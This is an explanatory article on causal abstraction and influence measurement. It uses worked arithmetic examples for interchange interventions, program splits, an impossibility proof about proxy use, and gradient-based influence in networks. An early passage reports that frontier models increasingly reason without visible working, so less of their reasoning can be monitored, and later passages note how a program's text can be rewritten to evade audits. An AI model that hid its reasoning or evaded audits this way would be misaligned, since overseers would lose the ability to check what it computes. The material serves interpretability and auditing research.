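# Causal Abstraction: Testing Whether a Model Computes an Intermediate Result

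## Why correct answers do not reveal the steps behind them

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account of how a detailed system works is true of that system. AI researchers apply it mainly to neural networks, to find out whether a network that gives right answers reaches them through a particular intermediate result. The standard example, from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), is a hypothetical network that takes in three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Suppose it never makes a mistake. It might add x and y first and then z, or y and z first and then x. It might also do no arithmetic and look up the answer in a table with 1,000 rows, one for each possible choice of three digits.

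Testing the network on more sums will not tell these methods apart. There are only 1,000 possible questions, and the network would give the same 1,000 answers whichever method it used. We need another way to show that a system computes a given intermediate result, here x + y, and then uses it to produce the answer. We have to show both, because a system could compute x + y without using it.

Having the system write out its working does not solve the problem, because written working is only more output, and the newest models need less of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written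 working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, so it will probably keep growing, and more of the working will happen where nobody can read it directly.

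### Functions and programs

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output, while a program is a series of steps for computing that output. Different programs can compute the same function, as (x + y) + z, x + (y + z) and the lookup table do. The claim that a model adds x and y first is about its program, so knowing which function the model computes isn't enough to establish it.

Could a clever enough definition of "uses x + y" get by on inputs and outputs alone? Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, proved that this cannot work for a closely related idea. They wanted to say when a decision program makes use of protected information about a person, such as whether she is pregnant, by way of a stand-in such as her shopping history. They wrote down four conditions that any definition ought to meet:

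- If the protected information is itself an input and affects the output, the program uses it.
- If a program uses the information, it still does so after someone replaces an input with a formula that predicts that input perfectly.
- Adding an input that has no effect makes no difference.
- If the inputs are statistically independent of the protected information, the program does not use it.

No definition based on functions alone can meet all four conditions, though each sounds harmless, because effects can cancel. Take a program that outputs a − b, where b is the protected information, and suppose that a and b are equal for everyone in the population. Changing b by itself changes the output, so the program uses b. Replacing b with the formula that predicts it, which is just a, turns the program into a − a. By the second condition, the new program still uses the protected information. But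 as a function it is the constant zero, the same as a program with no inputs, which cannot use anything. Datta and colleagues concluded that a workable definition has to take into account how the program is written.

Outputs can still provide evidence about a model's steps. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Negation reverses these judgements, so "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A short algorithm gets every case in their dataset right by finding the relation between the two words that differ, storing it, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". BERT, a language model they had trained on a standard collection of sentence pairs, scored 94.4% on examples without the negation and 2.2% on examples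 with it. The second score is so far below chance that it shows BERT was leaving out the reversal.

They then trained BERT on some of the negated examples and tested it on others. They kept the words that differed in the test separate from those that differed in training, so that memorised word pairs would not help. BERT now scored 90%. This is about as good as behavioural evidence gets, but the three researchers still called it weak, because there is "no formal relationship" between solving such a task and having any particular structure inside. That seems right, because although wrong answers can refute a proposed series of steps, many different series could produce the same right answers.

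### Layers and activations

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units, rather than an ordinary program with a line for x + y. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative numbers into zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives the right outputs.

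Anyone who has a network's weights can follow its whole calculation, multiplication by multiplication. As the Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to causal abstraction, this explains the network's behaviour in one sense. But it doesn't answer the questions people have about a network, such as whether it is safe to deploy. For that, they need a description in terms they understand and some guarantee that it accurately describes the calculation.

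Knowing what function a network computes does not tell researchers what its activations will look like. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear rule. The output of such a network is W₂W₁x, where x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and W₁x gives the activations of the hidden (middle) layer. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same, because the two changes cancel, but the hidden activations become QW₁x. To show how much freedom this kind of change allows, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the network still did its task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

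In the three-digit adder example, two networks each have three hidden units and output the sum of units 1 and 2.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x + y | z | y | x + y + z |
| Network B | x | y + z | y | x + y + z |

On the digits 1, 2, 3, the hidden activations are 3, 3, 2 in network A and 1, 5, 2 in network B. Both networks output 6. The matrix Q that turns A into B subtracts unit 3 from unit 1 and adds it to unit 2. In both networks, unit 3 stores y and has an output weight of zero.

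Different algorithms for the same task also arise in training, not only in constructions on paper. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock face. With the same training data, small changes to the settings or the starting weights led to quite different algorithms, and some networks ran several in parallel. Braun and colleagues do find that a network has much less freedom in its hidden activations if it has to keep working when noise disturbs its weights. Requiring it to tolerate noise in its inputs, or to be accurate on new examples, does not restrict the activations in this way.

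### Observing and intervening

To compare an algorithm with a network, we need to describe both in the same terms, and causal models let us do this. A causal model is a set of variables. The input variables are given their values, and each other variable has a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Geiger and Lu's hypothesis about the adder has two intermediate variables, S₁ = x + y and w = z, and an output, S₂ = S₁ + w. A model like this, which states the hypothesised algorithm in a few variables, is called a high-level model.

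A network is a causal model too. Each activation is a variable, and the weights determine how the variables affect one another. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write out one such model in full in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. In the first layer, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and both turn negative results into zero. The two activations are therefore both zero exactly when x₁ and x₂ are equal. Even in a network this small, it takes both activations to tell whether the two inputs are equal, because the first is also zero when x₁ is smaller and the second is also zero when x₁ is larger.

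The easiest way to look for an intermediate result in a network someone else built is to record its activations on many inputs and train a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict some quantity from them. Probing network A for x + y works perfectly, because unit 1 is x + y. It also works perfectly on network B, where the probe can get x + y right on all 1,000 inputs by adding unit 1 to unit 3. But network B adds y to z and then adds x, so the probe is what adds x to y. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues make a stronger version of the point with a network built so that a probe finds information in it that has no effect on the output. A probe measures association, meaning how well one quantity predicts another, so it can't show whether the network uses x + y to produce its answer.

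The alternative is to intervene. An intervention on a causal model sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes everything downstream while leaving everything upstream unchanged. For example, when the high-level model of the adder runs on the digits 1, 2, 3, S₁ is 3 and the output is 6. If we set S₁ to 9, the digits x and y are still 1 and 2, but the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If we had instead observed that S₁ was 9, we would have inferred that x and y were large. We learn nothing about x and y by setting S₁ to 9, but we do learn what depends on S₁.

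We can test both networks by running each on 1, 2, 3 while replacing the activations that supposedly hold x + y with the ones the network produces on 6, 3, 0, whose first two digits add up to 9. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. In network A, unit 1 becomes 9 and the output is 12, as the high-level model predicts. In network B, we replace units 1 and 3, the pair from which the probe read off the sum. Unit 1 becomes 6, unit 3 becomes 3, unit 2 keeps its value of 5, and the output is 11. Network A therefore passes this test and network B fails it, even though the two agree on every sum and the probe made no errors on either. A single replacement is only one piece of evidence, and the case for network A would depend on getting the predicted output for every pair of inputs.

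Scientists who study brains can rarely run experiments like this. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that in a network, the only limit on recording and changing the internal activity is the amount of computation required. It is still hard to decide which activations to replace and what to conclude from the result.

### Two lines of work

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University came to the problem through work on privacy and the auditing of automated decisions. In 2016 Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published Quantitative Input Influence, a measure of how much an input affects a program's decisions. The 2017 paper by Datta and colleagues extended that measure to values computed inside the program, and *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) built on both.

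Datta and colleagues take their leading example from the department store Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for inferring from purchases which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. They imagine a retailer that does this and hides it by sending the same advertisements to customers who are not pregnant but hardly ever look at advertisements, so that receiving one is no longer statistically associated with pregnancy. A second retailer picks customers by purchases unrelated to pregnancy, and its advertisements show no association either. An auditor who only compared outcomes with pregnancy would pass both. But the first retailer's program contains a condition on purchases that predicts pregnancy and changes who gets the advertisement. The 2017 paper gives a method for finding such conditions, assuming that the auditor can read the program and that the company running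 it is not trying to defeat the search.

Causal abstraction began with the more general question of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Chalupka, Rubenstein, Beckers, Halpern and others worked out answers between 2016 and 2019, without neural networks particularly in mind. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues applied an early form of the method to BERT, using interventions to follow up the behavioural tests on negation. The 2021 paper with the three-digit adder connected the method to the formal theory.

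The Carnegie Mellon auditor starts with a program and a worry about one kind of information, and searches the program's parts for a value that carries that information and affects the decision. A researcher using causal abstraction first writes down a whole algorithm, then has to find where in the network, if anywhere, its variables are. The auditor's job is easier in one respect, because each candidate for the intermediate result is already an expression in the program, which the auditor can remove to see what is left.

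## Splitting a program at an intermediate value

When an auditor cuts an expression out of a program, something has to mark the gap. Datta and colleagues mark it with a fresh variable, one that appears nowhere else in the program. A split of a program p then has three parts: an intermediate program p₁, which is the expression the auditor cut out; the fresh variable U; and a downstream program p₂, which is the original program with U in the gap. Putting p₁ back in place of U must give p again. In symbols, the split is (p₁, U, p₂) with p = [p₁/U]p₂. (Datta and colleagues write X for the fresh variable, but they also use X for inputs.)

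For example, we can split the program (x + y) + z at x + y. Then p₁ is x + y and p₂ is U + z. The variable U has to be fresh because substituting p₁ for U replaces every U in p₂. If the program already had an input called U, the substitution would replace that input too.

The downstream program can read the original inputs as well as U. For the retailer that disguises its use of pregnancy, p₁ is the condition on purchases, and p₂ is the rest of the decision, which still depends on how much attention the customer pays to advertisements.

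Because p₂ is a program and not just a record of what happened, we can use it to calculate what the result would have been if the intermediate value had been different. Cheney (2010), in *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, studied what a computer should record to explain how it got a result. Take a process with two steps, Y = X + 1 and Z = 2Y. If X is 3, a log of the run correctly contains Y = 4 and Z = 8. But we can't work out from the log alone that Z would have been 20 if Y had been 10. We can work it out from the split at Y, because its downstream program is 2U.

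Changing an intermediate value can also reveal what changing one input at a time does not. Cheney's example is a formula that divides by (x² − 1)y. When x is 1 and y is 0, the formula fails, and it still fails if we change only x or only y. Replacing the whole denominator with a nonzero number immediately shows that the denominator is the problem.

### A program with eight positions

Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with the program ite(x + y ≤ 0, 1, 0), where "ite" is short for if-then-else. The program returns 1 if x + y is at most 0, and 0 otherwise. Each expression in the program has a position, written as a string of digits, and each digit gives the number of the argument to enter next. Position 1 is the condition, x + y ≤ 0, and position 11 is the first argument of that condition, x + y. The position of the whole program is the empty string, ε.

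| Position | Intermediate program p₁ | Downstream program p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ite(x + y ≤ 0, 1, 0) | U |
| 1 | x + y ≤ 0 | ite(U, 1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | ite(x + y ≤ 0, U, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | ite(x + y ≤ 0, 1, U) |
| 11 | x + y | ite(U ≤ 0, 1, 0) |
| 12 | 0 | ite(x + y ≤ U, 1, 0) |
| 111 | x | ite(U + y ≤ 0, 1, 0) |
| 112 | y | ite(x + U ≤ 0, 1, 0) |

If x is 3 and y is −5, the split at position 11 gives an intermediate value of −2. The downstream program checks that −2 is at most 0 and returns 1.

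Most of these splits are not very interesting. Every program has a split at ε, three of the others cut out constants, and two cut out inputs. That leaves the sum and the condition. They are different intermediate values, even though the condition is computed from the sum, because the condition keeps only whether the sum was above 0.

### Repeated expressions and reordered sums

The program has eight positions but nine splits, because the number 0 occurs twice, once as a threshold and once as a result. Datta and colleagues let U replace an expression in one or more of the places where it occurs. The ninth split replaces both zeros, which makes p₂ equal to ite(x + y ≤ U, 1, U).

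This makes little difference with a constant, but it matters in a program like (x + y) × (x + y). When x + y is 4, setting U to 9 gives an output of 36 if we cut out one of the sums and 81 if we cut out both. An expression that occurs k times gives 2ᵏ − 1 splits. Repetition is common in decision forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests. Datta and colleagues trained a forest of three trees on US census data, and the same expression, involving a person's family relationship, appeared in all three.

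Sums cause a different problem. If a model computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₃x₃, no single part of that expression equals w₁x₁ + w₃x₃, even though adding those two terms first would give the same total. Datta and colleagues therefore ignore the order of addition and let p₁ be any subset of the terms.

This is the main reason the number of splits can grow so quickly. If we count each term as one expression, a sum of n terms has 2n − 1 splits when its order is fixed and 2ⁿ − 1 when it isn't. With ten terms, that is 19 splits versus 1,023, and with thirty, 59 versus more than a billion. Decision trees avoid the problem because they consist of tests rather than sums, so their splits grow only in proportion to their size. In the worst case, though, the number of splits is exponential in the size of the program, and checking them one by one soon becomes impractical.

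Ignoring the order also gives (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) the same splits. This suits an auditor who wants to know whether any part of a decision relies on protected information, since the order of addition usually reflects only how someone happened to type the formula. But a researcher who wants to know whether a system adds x and y first needs to keep the order, because without it the splits can't distinguish the two formulas.

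Even trying every subset of terms can miss the best match for protected information. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, point out that w₁x₁ + 0.5w₃x₃ may match it better than either w₁x₁ or w₁x₁ + w₃x₃. They therefore allow p₁ to take any fraction of each term, from none to all of it, and leave the rest in p₂. Without those limits, p₁ could be any weighted sum of the inputs, provided every weight is non-zero. Because there are infinitely many fractions to choose from, they search for the best ones by optimisation.

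### One function, different intermediates

Where we can split a program depends on how it is written, not on the function it computes. For example, x + y ≤ 0 is equivalent to x ≤ −y, so we can rewrite the example as ite(x ≤ −y, 1, 0) and get the same answer for every x and y. But we can't split the new program at x + y, because it never computes that sum.

*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) gives an older example, Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version takes remainders, and the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Given 14 and 4, both return 2, but the subtracting version computes 10 and 6 before it reaches 2, while the remainder version goes from 14 to 2 in one step.

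Blass and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about whether these two versions are the same algorithm, and that the level of description can settle the matter prematurely. For example, on a very simple computer that stores numbers as tally marks, the natural way to find a remainder is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions become the same program. They argue that no precise rule captures what we mean by "the same algorithm". Yanofsky (2006), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, likewise calls it "really a subjective decision" whether two programs are essentially the same.

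We can define a split for a particular program in a particular language without settling this. But this means that the claim "this system computes x + y on the way" is incomplete until we specify which description of the system we mean.

The definition of an intermediate value has to refer to the program's text. If we required only that f(x) = g(x, h(x)) for some function g, every quantity computable from the inputs would be an intermediate value of f with an effect on the output. This is because, for any numerical f and h, we can choose g(x, U) = f(x) + U − h(x). When U equals h(x), the last two terms cancel and leave f(x). When U takes another value, the output changes.

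### The impossibility proof

Another definition might avoid that result and still depend only on the function, but by Datta and colleagues' theorem it would have to break one of their four conditions for when a model uses protected information Z. Under explicit use, a model uses Z if Z is an input that affects the output. Under preprocessing, a model that uses Z still does so when one of its inputs is replaced by a perfect predictor of that input, computed from the other inputs. Under dummy, adding or removing an input that has no effect does not change whether the model uses Z. Under independence, a model does not use Z if its inputs, taken together, are independent of Z.

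The proof needs only three bits. Let X and Z be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let Y be X xor Z, which is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match.

| X | Z | Y = X xor Z | Y xor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two of X, Y and Z are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. The last column is the same as the first, because applying xor with Z twice undoes it. The argument then goes as follows:

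1. Start with a model that takes Y and Z and returns Y xor Z. Flipping Z flips the output, so by explicit use, the model uses Z.
2. Give the model X as an extra input, which it ignores. By the dummy property, it still uses Z.
3. Replace Y with X xor Z, which always predicts it correctly. The model now returns X xor Z xor Z, and by preprocessing, it still uses Z.
4. As a function, X xor Z xor Z is just X, so Z has become an input with no effect. Remove it. By the dummy property, the model that takes X and returns X uses Z.
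5. But X is independent of Z. By independence, this model does not use Z, which is a contradiction.

We have to give something up to avoid this problem. We could weaken explicit use, on the grounds that Y xor Z equals X for everyone in this population, so Z makes no difference in practice. But then a program could read a protected attribute, change its answer accordingly and still pass because another input happened to compensate. That compensation could fail if the population changed.

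Without preprocessing, a company could clear its program by replacing an input with a perfect predictor of it. The definition that Yeom and colleagues use for linear models has this weakness because it depends only on the weights. Suppose we add an unrelated input c to the earlier program a − b, in which a equals the protected input b for everyone. The new program, a − b + c, counts as using b because of the term −b. If we replace b with a, the program becomes a − a + c, so the weight on a is zero and the program no longer counts as using b.

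Without the dummy property, a model could count as using a fact because of an input it ignores, as happens under the overly broad definition with g and h. Without independence, we might have to conclude that a program that copies a coin flip uses a fact that is independent of the flip.

Datta and colleagues keep versions of all four properties and reject an assumption behind step 4, that two programs with the same function must get the same verdict. In the text X xor Z xor Z, we can cut out the last Z and get X xor Z xor U. Flipping U flips the output, so this program uses Z. The program X contains no Z to cut out, so it does not. (The freedom to cut out only some occurrences is essential here. If we replaced both copies of Z with U, they would still cancel.)

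This also explains why the definition splits the program. Suppose p₂ has an input U that carries the protected information and affects the output. By explicit use, p₂ uses the information. If we replace U with a program p₁ that computes it, then by preprocessing the combined program p = [p₁/U]p₂ uses the information too.

Two programs can behave identically and still get different verdicts. This would be strange in a theory of behaviour, but it seems right to accept this drawback in a theory of intermediate steps, because a program that computes X xor Z and then undoes it takes a step that a program simply returning X does not.

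### Hidden intermediates

Anyone who can choose a program's text can evade a definition that depends on it. If regulators banned the use of x + y, a programmer could write x ≤ −y instead. Ignoring the order of terms in a sum helps with some rewrites, but not with this one. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "does not respect semantic equivalence" and regard this as an unavoidable consequence of their theorem.

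Their main reply is to assume that the company cooperates with the audit. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), says directly that an adversary could defeat the method. It also proves that the search finds every split that meets its criteria, but adds that this guarantee is relative to a definition that doesn't cover every kind of indirect discrimination.

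Cooperation is a reasonable assumption for an internal audit, but it helps less when a learning algorithm wrote the program. Learning involves no intent to hide a quantity, but it doesn't necessarily gather that quantity into one expression either. Datta and colleagues note that many expressions can each have a small effect but a large one together. Their method examines expressions separately, so it can miss the combined effect. To catch it, p₁ would have to be a set of expressions, which would add many more possibilities to search.

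Neural networks make both problems worse. Datta and colleagues note that their language can express a deep network only as a "prohibitively large" program, and they expect such models to need new kinds of abstraction. The program is so large partly because their language cannot name a result and reuse it. Suppose a network has 1,000 units in each layer, each connected to every unit in the next layer. Written as a single expression, one third-layer unit contains 1,000 second-layer units, each of which contains 1,000 first-layer units. That makes a million copies, 1,000 for each first-layer unit. To remove one first-layer unit completely, we would have to find and replace all 1,000 of its copies.

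Causal models don't have this difficulty. Cheney observes that a causal model without loops can be read as a simple list of instructions, each assigning a value to a named variable that later instructions can use any number of times. In a network written this way, cutting out a unit means replacing one variable. The remaining difficulty is deciding which variables to cut out together and what they represent.

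### Slicing a network

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen, Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2018) applies the idea to networks that classify images. It defines a slice of a network f as a pair of functions, g and h, such that f(x) = g(h(x)). The function h turns the input x into a list of internal values, and g turns that list into the output. If we slice a network at a layer, the internal values are that layer's activations.

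The two networks in the three-digit example have these slices at their hidden layers:

| | h(x, y, z) | g(u₁, u₂, u₃) |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | (x + y, z, y) | u₁ + u₂ |
| Network B | (x, y + z, y) | u₁ + u₂ |

The two have the same g, so the whole difference between them is in h.

A slice is stricter than a split in that g receives only the internal values, while p₂ can also read the original inputs. To study a single unit j, Leino and colleagues use a slice that passes on the whole input and that unit's activation, h′(x) = (x, hⱼ(x)), where hⱼ computes the activation. The new g recomputes the other units in the layer from x and uses the activation it receives for unit j. This is a split in the original sense, with hⱼ as the intermediate program. For unit 1 of network A, p₁ is x + y and p₂ is U + z.

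Leino and colleagues also require that a unit's influence not depend on how we slice the rest of the network. If two slices compute the unit in the same way, and the output depends on it in the same way, its influence must be the same in both. They keep a version of the preprocessing property too, which avoids the contradiction because it applies to a particular slice, where the predictor that replaced an input is still visible as an internal value.

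In a network where each layer takes its input only from the layer before, we can slice at any layer. (If some connections skip layers, h also has to pass along whatever they carry.) We can do this even if the network's weights are random, so being able to slice a network is not evidence that it computes any particular intermediate result.

The formal definition also lets h mix the activations together as long as g can unmix them, because it requires only that g(h(x)) equals f(x). In network A, for example, h can apply the matrix Q from earlier, which turns the activations into those of network B, and adding the first two values still gives the right answer. Network A therefore has a slice that contains y + z, although none of its units computes that sum. We can say that A computes x + y and not y + z only if we also require slices to consist of whole units. That requirement is a choice about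 how to describe the network, much like the choice between x + y ≤ 0 and x ≤ −y.

Networks also lack the labels that make ordinary programs readable. In the retailer's program, p₁ is a condition on named purchases, so an auditor can see what it tests. In a network, hⱼ is a long calculation with thousands or millions of weights and no label to explain what the result means. Leino and colleagues interpret the result in a separate step. In VGG16, an image classifier, they looked for the internal feature that contributed most to the network choosing "sports car" over "convertible". They then highlighted the parts of each photograph that affected this feature, which was usually the top of the car.

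That makes sense, since the roof is the obvious difference between the two. But people chose the label "top of the car" by looking at the pictures, and the slice would be just as valid if the label were wrong. In causal abstraction, researchers commit beforehand to an alignment map, which pairs parts of the network with the variables of a high-level model, so that an experiment can prove them wrong.

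## Measuring how much the intermediate value affects the output

We can split a program at a value that the rest of the program doesn't use, such as unit 3 in both three-digit networks. To find out whether an intermediate value U affects the output, we have to change U in the downstream program and see whether the output changes.

The simplest test has a yes-or-no result. U is influential if, for some setting of the original inputs, two different values of U lead to different outputs. The inputs are held fixed because changing them could also change the output. Datta and colleagues note that computer security researchers already called this idea interference.

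One case is enough to pass this test, however rare. Suppose the adder outputs only whether the total is 27, which happens only when all three digits are 9. The sum x + y is still influential, because when z is 9, setting U to 18 gives "yes" and setting it to 17 gives "no". But the answer is "no" for 999 of the 1,000 inputs, and changing x + y hardly ever affects it. Read literally, the definition even allows setting U to values that p₁ never produces. If p₂ checked whether U was above 100, U would count as influential, although two digits never add up to more than 18.

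### Replacing the value at random

Datta and colleagues therefore also give a graded measure, which works as follows:

1. Draw two inputs, X and X′, independently from the population.
2. Run the program on X and note the output.
3. Compute the intermediate value on X′.
4. Run the downstream program on X with that value as U, and check whether the output is different.

The influence of the intermediate value is the probability that the output changes:

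ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′))]

Our earlier test of network A made one such replacement, with 1, 2, 3 as X and 6, 3, 0 as X′. To measure influence, we repeat the replacement over random pairs of inputs.

Let x, y and z each be equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. If the output is x + y + z, it changes whenever the new value of x + y differs from the old one. Of the 100 possible pairs of x and y, one adds up to 0, two add up to 1, and so on up to ten that add up to 9, then back down to one that adds up to 18. Two independent draws therefore give the same value of x + y with probability (1² + 2² + … + 10² + … + 2² + 1²)/100² = 670/10,000 = 0.067. The influence of x + y is 1 − 0.067 = 0.933.

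When the output indicates only whether the total is 27, it changes only if z is 9 and exactly one of the two values of x + y is 18. This has probability 0.1 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.002.

The score for x + y is low because the answer is almost always "no", whatever we replace. Even if we replaced the entire answer with the answer for another random input, it would change with probability only 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. The score for x + y is 99% of that, so we shouldn't conclude that the program barely relies on x + y.

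This could mislead an auditor. Suppose 2% of a retailer's customers are pregnant, and the retailer sends the advertisement to exactly those customers. The condition that detects pregnancy determines every decision, but its influence is only 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.04. An intermediate value with two possible values cannot score above 0.5. Datta and colleagues count a split as influential when its score passes a threshold, and a sensible threshold must depend on how much the decisions vary.

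### Quantitative Input Influence

The formula comes from earlier work on measuring how much inputs affect a program's output. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a hypothetical moving company whose hiring program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift weights, among other things. The two are correlated, so comparing hiring rates can't show which one the program uses. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the share of women hired stays the same. When the analyst does this with lifting ability instead, more women get hired, so the program is using lifting ability.

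Unary QII, the single-input measure, is the difference that such a replacement makes to some quantity of interest. This quantity could be the hiring rate for women, the gap in hiring rates between two groups, or the decision about one person. For one person, the measure is the probability that randomly replacing the input would change the decision. *Supervising Feature Influence* calls the average of this probability over everyone Average Unary QII. Applying this average to U gives the formula for splits.

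Replacing one input at a time can miss effects that need two changes. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a program that returns yes only for people who are old and have a high income. For someone young with a low income, changing either fact alone leaves the answer at no. They also trained a classifier on US census data, and for more than half of the 19,537 people they checked, no single input had any influence on its decision. Similarly, if two units in a network store the same value and either one is enough for the right answer, replacing only one of them does not change the answer.

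Set QII deals with this by replacing several inputs together, taking all the new values from the same person. If half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent, then replacing both the young person's age and income changes the answer a quarter of the time. To divide this quarter between age and income, the researchers use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds inputs to the set one at a time and credits each with the increase it brings, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of age and income comes second gets the whole quarter, so on average each gets an eighth.

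The score also depends on where the replacement values come from. Datta, Sen and Zick usually draw them from the population, but they also allow a fixed default. In the program that checks for 27, always replacing x + y with 18 changes the answer whenever z is 9 and x + y was not already 18. The influence is then 0.099, 50 times the earlier figure for the same program and intermediate value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining individual predictions, makes the point about the whole field that we can't interpret a score without knowing how the value was changed.

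In practice, researchers estimate influence by sampling. About 18,500 random pairs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the dataset. An error of 0.01 is acceptable for a score of 0.933, but it is five times as large as a score of 0.002.

### Outputs that are numbers

Checking whether the output changed makes sense for yes-or-no decisions, but not for predictions on a scale. If a model outputs 100x + y for digits x and y, both digits have an influence of 0.9, because a replacement digit differs from the original 90% of the time. But replacing x can change the output by up to 900, while replacing y changes it by at most 9.

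For linear regression, Yeom and colleagues therefore use the average squared change in the output. If P is the part of the model that we replace, this average equals twice the variance of P. They rescale it so that replacing the whole model gives 1:

Influence of P = Var(P)/Var(Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the model's output. In 100x + y, x now has an influence of 0.9999 and y has an influence of 0.0001. In the three-digit adder, x + y has an influence of 2/3, because it includes two of the three digits, which are independent and have equal variance.

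The score can be greater than 1. For example, in the earlier program a − b + c, a always equals b. If b is a random digit and c is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output always equals c, so its variance is 0.25, while the variance of b is 8.25. The influence of the term −b is then 33. This is reasonable, because replacing b in that term with its value from another input breaks the cancellation and can change the output by as much as 9, whereas the output normally varies by at most 1.

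### Gradients inside a network

Replacement takes a separate run for every unit and every pair of inputs. Leino and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes as we nudge that unit's activation slightly. Their measure requires three choices:

- The slice decides which internal values to study, usually the activations of one layer.
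- The quantity of interest is the number to explain, such as the network's score for "sports car", or that score minus its score for "convertible".
- The distribution of interest, P, decides which inputs to average over. It could be a single photograph, all photographs of sports cars or the whole dataset.

With h computing the internal values and g computing the quantity from them, the influence of unit j is its average gradient:

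χⱼ = ∫ ∂g/∂uⱼ P(x) dx, with the gradient taken at u = h(x)

In network A, g is u₁ + u₂, so units 1 and 2 each have an influence of 1 and unit 3 has an influence of 0.

Leino and colleagues derive the measure from conditions they think any measure of influence should meet. In a weighted sum, an input's influence should be its weight. Influence should also depend only on how the network behaves on inputs from the chosen distribution, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Random replacement doesn't meet this condition, since it can combine an intermediate value with inputs that would never occur alongside it.

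In 2018 they tested the measure on VGG16, the image classifier from their sports car example, using a layer of 4,096 units. For a given class, they kept the units with the strongest positive and negative influence on that class's score and set all the others to zero. They then measured recall, the share of that class's photographs that the network still labelled correctly. For chainsaws, recall rose from 0.14 in the full network to 0.71. When they chose the units by average activation instead, recall reached only 0.21. Selecting units by influence also worked best on the other four classes, and none of the reduced networks gave the label to a photograph of anything else.

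These are best-case scores, because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of units and reported the one with the highest recall. But they gave the activation-based method the same advantage. The two methods probably score differently because a unit can be very active on pictures of chainsaws without doing much to produce the answer "chainsaw".

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, extended the measure from single units to routes through a network. By the chain rule, the influence along a route is the product of the gradients at each step. BERT has too many routes to check them all, so their method starts from one input word and adds one internal position per layer, each time choosing the one that carries the most influence.

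Lu and colleagues tested BERT on sentences where it has to choose "is" or "are" to match a distant subject. When they kept only the positions that their search had found and set the rest to zero, accuracy stayed at 96%, the same as for the full network, compared with 55% for randomly chosen positions. About three quarters of the steps went through skip connections, which copy a word's activations to the next layer, rather than through attention heads, which move information between words. However, keeping only these more detailed routes reduced accuracy to 70%. The routes allow only one step per layer, which may leave out information that the network spreads over several.

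### When gradients and replacement disagree

A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the current activation, so it may not predict the effect of replacing that activation with a very different value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(u) = 1 − max(0, 1 − u). The output rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At u = 2 the gradient is zero, but replacing 2 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

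Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two values and multiplies the average by the distance. On the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half of the distance and 0 for the rest, so the result is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Leino and colleagues can get a similar measure by choosing that line as their distribution. But they don't accept that influence scores must add up to the total change. They consider dividing up credit for an output a different task from measuring how sensitive the output is.

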